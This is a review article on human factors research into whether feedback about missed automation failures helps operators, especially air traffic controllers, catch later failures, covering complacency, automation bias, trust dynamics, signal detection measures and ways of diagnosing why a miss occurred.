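# Feedback to human operators after missed automation failures

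## Automation failures, missed detections and kinds of feedback

Feedback on a missed automation failure is information given to the person supervising an automated system about a particular failure they did not catch. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments on failure detection since the 1960s, many of them in aviation. The practical question is whether an operator who learns of one miss is more likely to catch the next failure, and whether that improvement lasts for some weeks.

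Suppose an air traffic controller has fifteen aircraft on the screen and a program that predicts their paths and gives an alert if two of them will come closer than the required separation. Two airliners converge at 35,000 feet. The program has an outdated flight plan for one of them, predicts that it will have descended in time, and gives no alert. The controller is busy rerouting traffic around a storm. It has always been safe to assume that no alert means no conflict, so the controller never compares the two tracks. Then one of the pilots asks for a turn to avoid cloud, and the aircraft pass well clear of each other.

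Two aircraft on such a course are in conflict. The absent alert is an automation failure, and the controller's oversight is an operator miss. The term "automation failure" is not sharply defined. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a commentary on earlier work by Skraaning and Jamieson, discusses how the concept runs into limits as one draws the boundary of the system wider. In the example, the program computed correctly from bad data, so one could attribute the failure to whoever did not update the flight plan. This makes no difference to the controller's task, and in the broad sense an automation failure occurs whenever the automation does not do its job, whatever the cause.

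It is also hard to say how often a real system fails. In a technical note on the Conflict Probe in its en route control software, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) observed that the probe can show very high or very low accuracy depending on the technique of analysis. Anyone who wants to tell controllers how reliable their automation is must first decide which technique to use.

### Why a missed failure may teach nothing

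The automation gives no alert both when there is no conflict and when it misses one. A controller who doesn't notice the missed conflict therefore counts the failure as another success, unless someone points it out or its consequences become visible.

If the program fails on 5 conflicts in 100 and the controller notices only 2 of the 5, the program seems 98% reliable when it is 95% reliable. In general, the failure rate an operator observes is the true rate multiplied by the share of failures he or she catches. If the operator responds to this overestimate of reliability by checking less, that share falls, the automation seems even more reliable, and the operator has even less reason to check. Nothing within this loop corrects the overestimate.

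Some failures come to the operator's attention through an outside event, such as a pilot querying a clearance or a last-minute collision warning. Autopilot research from the 1960s gives an idea of how much a visible consequence helps detection. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of failure-detection research, describes a simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which the autopilot failed during final approach. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures when the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 when it pushed the aircraft slowly off course. They took about 7 seconds on average to notice the slow drift, and nearly 16 seconds to notice a dead autopilot when no caution light came on. A conflict-detection program that gives no alert resembles the dead autopilot because the display shows nothing new.

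Even the errors that operators notice may be weak evidence that an aid has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026) in which 60 people worked with a decision aid whose reliability, initially 75% or 90%, could fall by 5 or 10 percentage points without notice. A fall of 5 points adds, on average, one error in 20 trials. An operator who saw every error would have trouble telling that increase from bad luck, and missing some errors leaves less evidence to judge by.

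Operators who notice a failure do not necessarily change their habits either. Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), a companion review, reports experiments by Riley in which people could choose whether to hand a simple classification task to a computer. The proportion of students who used the automation did not drop after it failed, and in a follow-on experiment a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the failure period. Feedback about a miss therefore has to both make the failure known and change what the operator does next.

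### Complacency, automation bias and the first failure

Complacency means checking automation less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. This definition describes behaviour, unlike older usage. Gawron quotes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from American aviation, as defining complacency as a state of mind, a "self-satisfaction" that may lead to non-vigilance because the person assumes without good reason that all is well. A state of mind is hard to observe and harder to correct, but checks can be counted, at least in a simulator.

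Under the behavioural definition, a controller who checks as often as they should is not complacent, but will still miss a failure now and then because no one can look at every pair of aircraft all the time. A single miss found in an incident review therefore does not prove complacency, and feedback that treats it as proof may well be wrong.

Automation bias means relying on automated advice, or on the absence of it, instead of checking the evidence oneself. It overlaps with complacency but also includes acting on wrong advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated the two by how the automation fails after a long run of being correct. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice brings out complacency. Under this distinction, the silent conflict program is a case of complacency, and a program that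 proposed a turn into a third aircraft's path would be a case of automation bias.

The run of correct performance in that design matters because people may respond worse to the first failure of automation they trust than to later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. If the effect is real, people should do somewhat better at a second failure even without feedback, and an evaluation of feedback has to allow for that improvement.

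The degree of automation is how much of the work the automation does, from highlighting information to deciding and acting. Kaber and Endsley's ten-level scale, which Gawron reproduces, divides the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and shows whether the human, the computer or both do each task at each level. A conflict program that only alerts shares the monitoring with the controller, who does the other three tasks. If the program also chose a new heading and sent it to the aircraft, the controller would have little to do except watch.

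Studies have long disagreed about whether people are worse at catching failures when they monitor a system than when they control it themselves. Kessel and Wickens found repeatedly that people were slower to detect a failure in a tracking task when they monitored it than when they steered by hand. Ephrath and Curry found the reverse with 15 professional pilots landing a simulator with no outside visibility. The pilots missed failures only on an axis they were flying manually. Gawron reviews both lines of work and finds plausible Rouse's explanation that manual control helps if it supplies cues to the failure and leaves enough attention free to use them. A controller never feels the system through a joystick, so the tracking results probably carry over poorly. An experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, also in Gawron's review, is closer to control-room work. It had 30 maritime students diagnose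 faults, and compared a fully automated system with one that made the students enter values themselves. Both systems gave the same advice, but the students took more wrong actions with the fully automated one.

### The experiments of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the standard demonstration that complacency measurably worsens performance. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a desktop flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a Navy report, describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults.

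Four gauges had constantly moving pointers. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, at unpredictable moments, one pointer shifted away from the centre. When the routine caught the fault a red light came on and the computer corrected it within 4 seconds. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had to notice the fault and press a key. The experimenters varied how often the routine worked:

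| Condition | Faults the automation caught, per block of 16 | Failures left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Alternating | 14 and 9 in turn | 2 and 7 in turn |

The constant and alternating groups did not differ reliably in the first block, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, people with alternating reliability were catching more than 80% of the failures, while those with constant reliability still caught few. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but did not reach the alternating group's level.

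Over the ten blocks in which the automation ran, the constant-low participants met 70 failures, the constant-high participants 20, and the alternating group 45, the average of the other two. Detection did not differ significantly between the constant-low and constant-high subgroups, though with 24 people split four ways, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly see a device behave in one way form a view of it early and stop revising it.

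When a participant caught a fault, the pointer immediately jumped back to the centre and stood still for 1.5 seconds, which confirmed the success. When a participant missed one, the fault corrected itself 10 seconds after it had begun, with no comparable signal that it had been missed. So although 70 failures provided a great deal of experience, participants who missed most of them experienced automation that seemed to work. The study had no group that received feedback on its misses, so it cannot show that such feedback would have closed the gap.

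The participants in the 1993 paper were able to see the faults, because they detected them very efficiently when gauge monitoring was their only task, whether reliability was constant or alternating. They missed faults when steering and fuel competed for their attention. The experimenters in the Navy report had told participants to concentrate on those two tasks because the gauges would be automated, but had also warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they must catch what it missed. Some of the neglect therefore came from participants following instructions. Controllers get no such instruction, although a busy sector may have much the same effect.

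Other features limit the comparison with a control room. A failure every few minutes is far more than any working conflict program would produce. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even with automation between 99% and 100% reliable, but they did not test such automation. Participants also have to catch a pointer within 10 seconds, whereas a conflict usually takes minutes to develop and gives the controller several chances to look. The participants were not professionals, but Gawron summarises a later chapter by Parasuraman and others that also gives a result for pilots. In that chapter, people doing the gauge task by hand detected 70% of engine malfunctions, and people supervising the automation detected fewer than 40%. The figure for pilots was under 60%, so experience did not remove the problem.

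### What practice, training and instructions do

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments. They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and cannot be prevented by training or instructions. They attributed both complacency and automation bias to where people direct their attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the automation together.

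The finding that simple practice does not overcome complacency leaves open what practice would do if someone told operators about each miss. Simple practice means more time on the task, and in a set-up like the gauge experiment, operators don't learn of their misses by spending more time on it. If they count missed failures as successes, we would expect such practice to fail.

The conclusion about automation bias is harder to dismiss because it covers training in general, and miss feedback is a form of training. Still, telling people beforehand that automation can err differs from showing a controller the two aircraft that he or she overlooked an hour ago. The gauge participants had received such a general warning, and those whose automation had constant reliability still missed most of what they should have caught. Preventing a bias is also a stricter standard than reducing it, and a reduction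 would still be useful in a control room. If attention is the cause, feedback has to redirect a controller's attention while other traffic competes for it. Knowing the program's weaknesses doesn't help a controller who still never checks the aircraft pairs it hasn't flagged.

### Four choices in giving feedback

The term "feedback" covers messages that have little in common, so a result found with one kind may not hold for another. Anyone designing feedback makes four choices, knowingly or not.

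Feedback can describe a single event or summarize many. Miss feedback identifies a particular failure, for example by telling the operator which two aircraft were involved, when it happened, and that there was no alert. This can show the operator where they should have looked. Summary feedback gives performance over many events, such as a hit rate, without identifying any of them. A single striking case may distort an operator's belief about how often failures occur, and a summary can correct it. Research on sustained monitoring uses the term "knowledge of results" for telling people whether, or how fast, they responded correctly. Experimenters in that field may give it after each response or as a total.

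Feedback can also differ in whether it reports the operator's record ("You caught three of the last five failures") or the automation's ("The program failed to alert on 5 of the last 400 conflicts"). A controller could hear the second without learning anything about his or her own checking. Miss feedback on an event always carries some information about both, since it tells the operator that the automation failed and that he or she did not notice. If behaviour then changes, it is hard to say which piece of information caused the change.

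In a simulator, the experimenter can announce a miss the moment it happens because he or she wrote the script. In live operations, a system that detected the conflict at the time would have given an alert, so feedback about a miss tends to come later, from recorded radar data or an incident report, unless a second safeguard catches the conflict first. Delayed feedback avoids interrupting a controller in heavy traffic, but by then the controller may no longer remember what he or she was attending to.

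Operators who expect someone to review their misses may check more carefully even before they receive any feedback. Comparing a group that receives feedback with a group that is told nothing about it therefore can't separate the effect of this expectation from the effect of the information in the feedback. Separating them requires a group that expects feedback but has not yet received any.

| Example | Event or summary | Whose record | Timing | Received or expected |
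|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator freezes and marks the pair the trainee has just missed | Event | Both | Immediate | Received |
| Supervisor replays a conflict missed the day before | Event | Both | Delayed | Received |
| Controller gets a monthly hit rate | Summary | Operator | Delayed | Received |
| Bulletin reports how many conflicts the program missed last month | Summary | Automation | Delayed | Received |
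| Notice announces that a supervisor will go through missed conflicts after the shift | Event | Both | Delayed | Expected only |

Participants in the gauge experiment received immediate event feedback on their hits and a summary of their performance after the training session, before the automation came on. They received no event feedback on misses.

### Better detection or readier reporting

Suppose controllers catch 60% of automation failures before receiving miss feedback and 80% afterwards. They may have become better at telling failures from normal events, or they may now question the program at the slightest doubt. The hit rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, also uses the false alarm rate, which here is how often controllers question the program when it is working correctly.

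Let H be the hit rate, the share of automation failures that the operator reports. Let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of normal events that the operator wrongly reports as failures. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d', and criterion, written c, are then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

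c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity measures how well a person tells failures from normal events, and a sensitivity of zero means the person is guessing. The criterion, c, measures how readily the person reports a failure. It is positive when the person is reluctant to report, negative when the person is eager to, and zero when the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. For convenience, the formulas assume that the evidence for failures and for normal events follows two normal distributions of equal spread, which is seldom exactly true.

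In the next case, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 15% and the hit rate from 60% to 80%. For comparison, the bottom row of the table shows the same gain in hits with no rise in false alarms.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.64 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| After feedback | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −1.04 | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| Same hits, no extra false alarms | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.84 | −1.64 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

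Sensitivity stays near 1.9 while the criterion falls from about 0.70 to 0.10, so the controllers report failures more readily but are no better at telling them apart from normal operation.

The feedback may still be worthwhile. In 1,000 events that include 10 automation failures, the controllers would catch 6 failures and raise about 50 false alarms before feedback, and catch 8 and raise about 149 afterwards. They catch two more failures but raise about 99 more false alarms, so the change is a net benefit only if missing a failure is at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm. It may well be when a miss could lead to a collision and a false alarm takes only a few seconds of extra checking. The answer is less clear if each false alarm means turning an aircraft unnecessarily in a full sector.

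These measures are hard to use when failures are rare. A controller who encounters one failure in a trial has a hit rate of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite, so an evaluator must collect many failures per person, pool data across people, or apply a correction such as adding half an event to each count. Pooling usually understates sensitivity when people differ in how readily they report failures. An evaluator who records only whether controllers caught the failures has H but not F, and can compute neither measure.

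## How operators do at a second failure after meeting a first

Judging miss feedback requires knowing how well the same operators would have handled the next failure without it. If the first-failure effect is real, they would do somewhat better at the second failure than at the first even without feedback, so feedback helps only if they improve more with it than they would have without it.

### Sethumadhavan's two scenarios

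Sethumadhavan (2009), in *Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance*, compared four types of automation in a simulated air traffic task. Her dissertation, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, gives the number of participants as 72. She trained them on a simple simulator, so they were presumably not working controllers. Each participant had one of these aids:

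- colour-coded altitudes (information acquisition)
- highlighting of aircraft that might collide (information analysis)
- recommendations for avoiding the collision (decision and action selection)
- automatic resolution of the collision (action implementation)

Sethumadhavan also measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what it will lead to. According to the trade site AviationPros, the simulation froze at random times and participants had to recreate the display from memory, including each aircraft's location, altitude, heading, destination and call sign. The group with colour-coded altitudes did far better than the other three.

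When the automation failed, the three groups with more automation took significantly longer to detect an upcoming collision than the group with colour-coded altitudes. Sethumadhavan attributed the delay to poorer awareness of altitude and destination. Statistically, awareness mediated the effect, meaning that more automation went with poorer awareness, which in turn went with slower detection. As an invented example, if automatic resolution lowers a person's awareness score by 10 points and each lost point adds half a second to detection, poorer awareness accounts for 5 seconds of the delay.

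These two attributes plausibly matter because they help a controller work out where two aircraft will be in a few minutes. But Sethumadhavan varied the automation and only measured awareness, so the link between awareness and reaction speed is a correlation. People who were better at the task may have both remembered more and reacted faster.

She expected one failure to make people more cautious, so she had them complete another scenario in which the automation failed again. The groups with more automation still had lower situation awareness and were slower to detect the failure. This second result deserves less weight than the first because it comes from her own description in the AviationPros account, which gives no figures, and the abstracts of the paper and the dissertation don't mention it.

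It also compares groups with each other, so it doesn't show whether people improved from one scenario to the next. Suppose the participants with colour-coded altitudes took 20 seconds at the first failure and 15 at the second, while those with automatic resolution took 40 and then 30. The second group would have improved by 10 seconds but would still be slower. It would also be slower if nobody had improved. The result shows only that one failure was not enough for people with more automation to catch up with the others.

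It is also unclear whether the participants knew about the collisions they had missed. Neither of the two abstracts mentions feedback on misses, nor does the AviationPros account. Participants who detected the first collision late knew that the automation had failed, but any who missed it and were not told would have gone into the second scenario trusting the automation as before. If the groups with more automation had more of these uninformed participants, part of their slowness at the second failure came from not knowing about the first, and feedback on misses might have helped them.

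In remarks published by General Aviation News (2009), Sethumadhavan said that controllers come to rely too much on automation and then find it hard to take back control. Over-reliance and poor awareness should affect responses to a second failure differently. If people check too little because they overestimate the automation, noticing a failure should correct their estimate and narrow the gap between groups. If they lose track of altitudes and destinations because the automation does the work that used to make them look, the gap should remain, since the automation does the same work in the second scenario.

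The lasting gap fits the second explanation better, at least for participants who noticed the first failure. A controller who noticed it already knows that the program can fail. Telling that controller about a miss would help only if it led them to track the aircraft more regularly, which takes time that the automation was supposed to save.

### Simulations with one failure and with six

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run similar simulations with far more participants. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people one or both of two aids. The first highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left the participant to resolve the conflicts. The second resolved conflicts automatically. The automation failed once for each participant. The table compares the other groups with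 the group that had only automatic resolution, by how many people missed that failure.

| Aids provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Automatic resolution | Comparison group |
| Both | Automatic resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

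When the highlighting kept working, participants also detected the failure of automatic resolution 23.6 seconds faster. Bowden and colleagues concluded that people had relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. Aircraft pairs without a highlight got little scrutiny, like the airliners in the earlier example for which the program gave no alert.

The automation failed only once in this design. No earlier failure had put participants on guard, so the result is a clean measure of how people respond to a first failure, but it cannot show whether they learn from one. Bowden and colleagues do not say in their abstract what participants saw after missing the conflict, but no signal at that point could have changed the result.

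In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students each complete three half-hour scenarios with ten conflicts each. The automation failed on two conflicts per scenario, so each student faced six failures. Half of the students worked with highlighting and half with automatic resolution. They also had to accept aircraft into the sector and hand them off as they left, with a median of eight aircraft on the screen.

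Participants received immediate event feedback on both misses and false alarms. If they missed a conflict, an alert sounded as soon as the two aircraft came too close, and the aircraft turned from green to yellow until they were properly separated again. An alert also sounded if participants intervened in a pair that was not in conflict. The alerts gave no explanation, so after a miss, participants had to work out that the automation should have dealt with the pair and what signs of the conflict had been visible.

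All 204 people received these alerts, so there was no group without feedback for comparison. Griffiths and colleagues were studying a different question, whether a person's workload, fatigue, trust and engagement shortly before a failure predicted the response to it, so they pooled the six failures. A researcher could add the position of each failure, from first to sixth, to the same analysis of the 1,224 responses (204 people times 6 failures).

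Such an analysis would have plenty of variation to explain. About 63% of the variation in whether participants resolved a missed conflict, and about 85% of the variation in how long they took, was within persons, meaning that the same person did well at one failure and badly at another. Learning could explain some of this, but so could differences in how difficult the conflicts were or how busy the participant was at the time.

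Participants with automatic resolution took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, which agrees with Sethumadhavan's finding for a first failure. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they resolved. This is surprising because Bowden and colleagues found that the miss rate was 42 percentage points higher when highlighting failed than when automatic resolution failed.

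Perhaps the alerts taught the highlighting group, over several failures, to look beyond the highlighted pairs. If so, that group should have missed many conflicts at the first failure and far fewer by the sixth. But the two experiments may also differ in other important ways. The students in the six-failure experiment had spent an hour beforehand judging by eye whether pairs of aircraft would conflict, which may have made them less dependent on highlighting from the start.

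Even a clear improvement over the six failures would only partly carry over to controllers. Six failures in 90 minutes keep reminding participants that the program can fail, whereas a controller may work for weeks between two failures of a good conflict program. In live traffic, other safeguards or luck will also often keep a missed conflict from becoming a loss of separation, so the controller will get no yellow signal on the screen.

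### What to expect from people who missed the first failure

Miss feedback goes to people who have missed something, and they are not a typical sample of operators. Suppose that half of a large group of controllers catch 90% of automation failures and the other half catch 50%, and that nobody learns anything from one failure to the next. Of the controllers who miss the first failure, five in six will then come from the weaker half. The share of them who catch the second failure is

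(1/6 × 0.90) + (5/6 × 0.50) = 0.57

By the same reasoning, 76% of those who caught the first failure will catch the second.

Suppose a supervisor talks to everyone who missed the first failure, and 57% of them catch the next one. The talk had no effect in this example, but the supervisor may credit it with raising detection from zero to more than half. A colleague who compares these controllers with those who caught the first failure may conclude that the talk did harm. To see that it had no effect, an evaluator would need to compare them with controllers who also missed the first failure but got no feedback. That comparison is reliable only if feedback is assigned at random.

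The 57% depends on how much the controllers differ. If each controller caught 70% of failures, then 70% of those who missed the first would catch the second. Each evaluation of feedback therefore needs its own baseline.

### How trust falls and recovers

People who notice a failure usually trust the automation less afterwards. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured this change trial by trial. Their 75 participants looked at a series of pictures and later had to identify which picture in a pair they had seen. In each of 40 trials, participants first chose alone, then saw an automated aid's recommendation and made a final choice. The screen showed whether the final choice was correct, and participants rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the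 group.

| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The two remaining combinations were too rare to analyse. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by roughly two to four times as much as a correct one raised it, but at these averages three or four routine successes, which each raise trust by 1.2 points, make up for one failure. If a conflict program handles 95 conflicts in 100 correctly, about 19 successes separate one failure from the next, so a controller's trust would normally have recovered long before the second failure. This is a rough estimate, because a failure that nearly causes a collision may well lower trust far more than a wrong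 hint about a picture.

Trust also fell more when participants got the answer wrong (5.0 points) than when they ignored the bad advice and got it right (3.7). Yang and colleagues call this an outcome bias, since the aid's error was the same in both cases. This bias could weaken the effect of miss feedback in air traffic control. A controller may not trust the program any less after learning that it missed a conflict if the two aircraft passed well clear because a pilot happened to ask for a turn.

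People in this experiment could always tell whether the aid had been right, because there were only two pictures and the screen showed whether their final answer was correct. The results therefore cover only failures that people knew about. If a controller never learns that the aid missed a conflict, the aid will seem to have worked, and the controller's trust in it should rise slightly.

Yang and colleagues also summarise an older study by Lee and Moray (1992), in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. A pump failed on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. The 13 fault-free trials in between had probably restored some of the participants' trust, because the second drop would be hard to explain if they had stayed as wary as they were after the first.

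Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured people's behavior and their trust in the automation. Participants drove a simulator in which the car steered itself. They were free to do other things but had to take over in certain situations. In the last of three drives, the automation failed either early or late. Trust fell immediately and then recovered fully. Monitoring rose as soon as the failure started and fell as soon as it ended.

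For some time after the failure, the drivers trusted the automation less but did not monitor it more. Extra monitoring that ends when the failure does will not help operators detect the next one. Driving differs from air traffic control in many ways, but a controller who has dealt with one missed conflict also has other work waiting and may return to the old routine just as quickly.

How much trust people lose also seems to depend on how visible the failure is. *Under pressure*, another study of simulated automated driving, compared a ransomware attack with turn signals that silently stopped working. Trust fell more after the ransomware attack, which the paper attributes partly to silent failures being easier to miss when drivers are busy with something else. But a ransom demand is also far more alarming than a dead turn signal, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

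### Why lower trust may not improve detection

Griffiths and colleagues found that participants were less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed when they trusted the automation less than usual. They paused the task every three minutes to ask participants to rate their trust from 1 to 10, and averaged the last two ratings before each failure. In a logistic regression, each additional point of trust relative to a participant's own average was associated with 1.36 times the odds of resolving the conflict.

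The effect appeared with highlighting, where the factor was 1.54, but not with automatic resolution. Griffiths and others had found in an earlier experiment with automatic resolution that a rise in trust was associated with slower responses, but the new experiment did not replicate this. The relation between trust and detection thus varied between experiments, even though they came from one laboratory and used the same simulated task and similar students.

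Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may reflect a participant's confidence in predicting what the automation will do. Someone who has worked out what the highlighting can and can't do may both trust it more and know when to look for themselves. Alternatively, a participant in a difficult stretch may miss a conflict, trust the automation less after the alert, and then miss the next conflict because the stretch is still difficult. Participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point of workload above their own average, and 1.40 times less likely for each point of fatigue. The researchers analysed trust, workload and fatigue in separate models, so the result for trust does not account for workload or fatigue.

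Distrust also doesn't guarantee attention. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, participants monitored an autopilot that steered an unmanned aircraft around obstacles. It made 5 errors in one condition (7% of trials) and 27 in the other (40%), and an orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the aircraft came too close. Participants had good reason to distrust an autopilot that failed so often, but their minds wandered about as much in both conditions, so one reported miss is unlikely to make much difference.

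A controller who does pay more attention still has to decide where to look. Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs, most of which the controller can dismiss at a glance because the aircraft are at different altitudes or flying apart. Suppose that 20 pairs remain and the controller has time to check 4 of them properly. If the program has missed a conflict in one of the 20, the controller has a 20% chance of finding it. A controller who distrusts the program might make time for 6 pairs, which raises the chance to 30% but takes time away from other work. Knowing which few pairs the program is likely to get wrong would help much more, but the controller does not learn that by losing trust in the program.

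Finally, a distrustful operator may intervene more readily, which changes the response criterion but not sensitivity. The highlighting group in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment trusted its aid less than the other group and raised more false alarms, but did not resolve significantly more of the missed conflicts. Lower trust may not have caused the extra false alarms, because the aid also highlighted near-misses, which tend to prompt them.

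## Finding the cause of a miss and choosing what to tell the operator

A controller who trusts the program less after learning of a miss still needs to know where to look. The right feedback depends on why the controller missed the conflict, so whoever gives it should reconstruct the event, then find the cause, and only then choose the message. General advice such as "check more carefully" is useless to a controller who looked straight at the two aircraft and decided they would pass well clear.

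### Reconstructing the event

In the earlier example of two airliners converging at 35,000 feet, the supervisor needs the radar tracks, the flight plans the program was using, a recording of the controller's display and inputs, and the radio recording. These show when the conflict first became visible, what the display showed from then on, what else the controller was doing, and how long there was to act. Suppose both aircraft were level and visibly converging from 14:06, and the pilot asked for a turn at 14:12. The controller then had six minutes to catch the conflict, and spent them rerouting five other aircraft around the storm.

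Sometimes the controller had no reasonable chance of catching the failure. If the display had also shown a wrong altitude, checking the pair would have revealed nothing, and the people who maintain the flight data would have needed the feedback more than the controller did.

The supervisor reviewing a miss knows which pair of aircraft mattered, which the controller did not know at the time. Replaying only those two aircraft makes almost any miss look inexcusable, so replaying the whole sector at normal speed is fairer. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, has developed a Recovery from Automation Failure Tool to analyse how people are likely to recover from disturbances in the system. The tool draws on earlier research and interviews with 30 staff at three European control centres. It places the recovery in its context, which helps reviewers avoid judging the controller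 by the outcome alone.

### Four causes and the evidence for them

A controller can miss a conflict in at least four ways, and each calls for a different message.

| Cause | Evidence | Message that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Did not look | No gaze on the pair and no inputs for either aircraft while the conflict was visible | Which pair it was, when the conflict became visible, and what should have prompted a check |
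| Looked without noticing | Gaze rested on both aircraft, but the controller remembers nothing unusual and spots the conflict easily on replay | What the display showed at that moment, and which readouts to compare |
| Misjudged the geometry | The controller remembers deciding that the aircraft would pass clear, and makes similar errors in a test without automation | The expected and the actual separation, followed by practice on similar pairs |
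| Saw the problem and deferred to the automation | The controller measured the distance or remembers a doubt, but did not act because there was no alert | How often the program is wrong in such cases, and that the controller may act without an alert |

The first and last causes overlap, since a controller who doesn't look at a pair because there is no alert is also relying on the program. But a controller who defers to the program already has evidence of the conflict, so telling them where to look adds nothing.

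Display logs are the easiest evidence to collect. If the controller opened the flight details of one aircraft or measured the distance between the two, they had at least looked. But a controller can compare two tracks without touching anything, so the absence of these actions from the log doesn't mean they didn't look.

Eye tracking can help find the cause of a miss. In *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, Li and Li recorded the eye movements of 26 people in a simulated control task and trained software to tell correct detections of a warning from three kinds of failure: 108 cases of what they call ordinary blindness, 109 cases of looking but failing to see, and 95 misinterpretations. The best software classified 74% of cases correctly, and it was better at recognising the first two kinds of failure than at telling misinterpretations from correct detections.

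That accuracy is good enough to start an enquiry but not to finish one, because a supervisor who relied on such software alone would get the wrong cause about one time in four and might then send the controller the wrong message. The participants were also responding to visible warnings. A conflict without an alert has no single place on the screen where the controller ought to look, and the controller can notice it only by comparing two aircraft that may be far apart. If the controller looked at both aircraft, the cause could still be any of the last three in the table.

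The supervisor has to talk to the controller to tell those apart, preferably soon, and should ask an open question, such as "What did you expect these two to do?", before revealing that the two were in conflict. Once people know the outcome, they easily persuade themselves that they had a doubt, or that they never had one. Controllers may also be reluctant to admit that they deferred to the program if they expect blame for it. The interview is therefore weak evidence by itself, but much stronger when it agrees with the logs.

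### Testing whether the controller can judge the conflict unaided

Misjudged geometry is easy to overlook because it can resemble complacency from outside. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude fly at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, on paths that cross at a right angle. If one reaches the crossing point half a minute before the other, they pass within

8 × 0.5 / √2 = 2.8 nautical miles

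of each other, which is a conflict where the required separation is 5 miles. If the gap were a full minute, they would stay 5.7 miles apart. A controller who misjudges the gap by half a minute will leave the pair alone, however conscientiously they checked it.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) studied how much manual skill matters when people supervise automation in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*. Participants first judged whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict by comparing their arrival times at the point where their paths crossed. They then supervised automation that partially or fully detected and resolved conflicts in a simulated air traffic task. Those with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed, but manual skill left a substantial share of the differences in performance unexplained.

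This supports testing manual skill after a miss, but a low score does not establish the cause. People who are good at judging pairs may also be more motivated or better at dividing their attention, and a correlation cannot show that practice in judging pairs would help people catch more failures. The unexplained share also means skilled people miss failures for other reasons, so it would be a mistake to send every controller who misses a conflict to geometry practice.

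A useful test resembles the missed conflict and includes pairs of aircraft that are not in conflict, since otherwise the controller could score perfectly by calling every pair a conflict. If the controller identifies 9 of 10 conflicts and wrongly flags only 1 of 10 safe pairs, lack of skill is an unlikely cause. If they flag 5 of 10 in both groups, they are doing no better than guessing. A good score makes practice a poor remedy, but it leaves some doubt about the cause because judging one pair at a time is easier than judging pairs during a storm.

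### Changing how far operators follow the automation

Controllers can defer to a program for several reasons. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three kinds of error in deciding whether to use automation. Operators may not recognise that they have a choice, they may misjudge how well the automation or manual control would work, or they may knowingly choose the worse option. A controller who thinks that only the program may resolve a conflict needs to know that controllers may do so too. One who overestimates the program needs information about its record. That information probably won't help a controller who knows that the program is unreliable in a given situation but follows it anyway, perhaps because following it is easier to defend afterwards.

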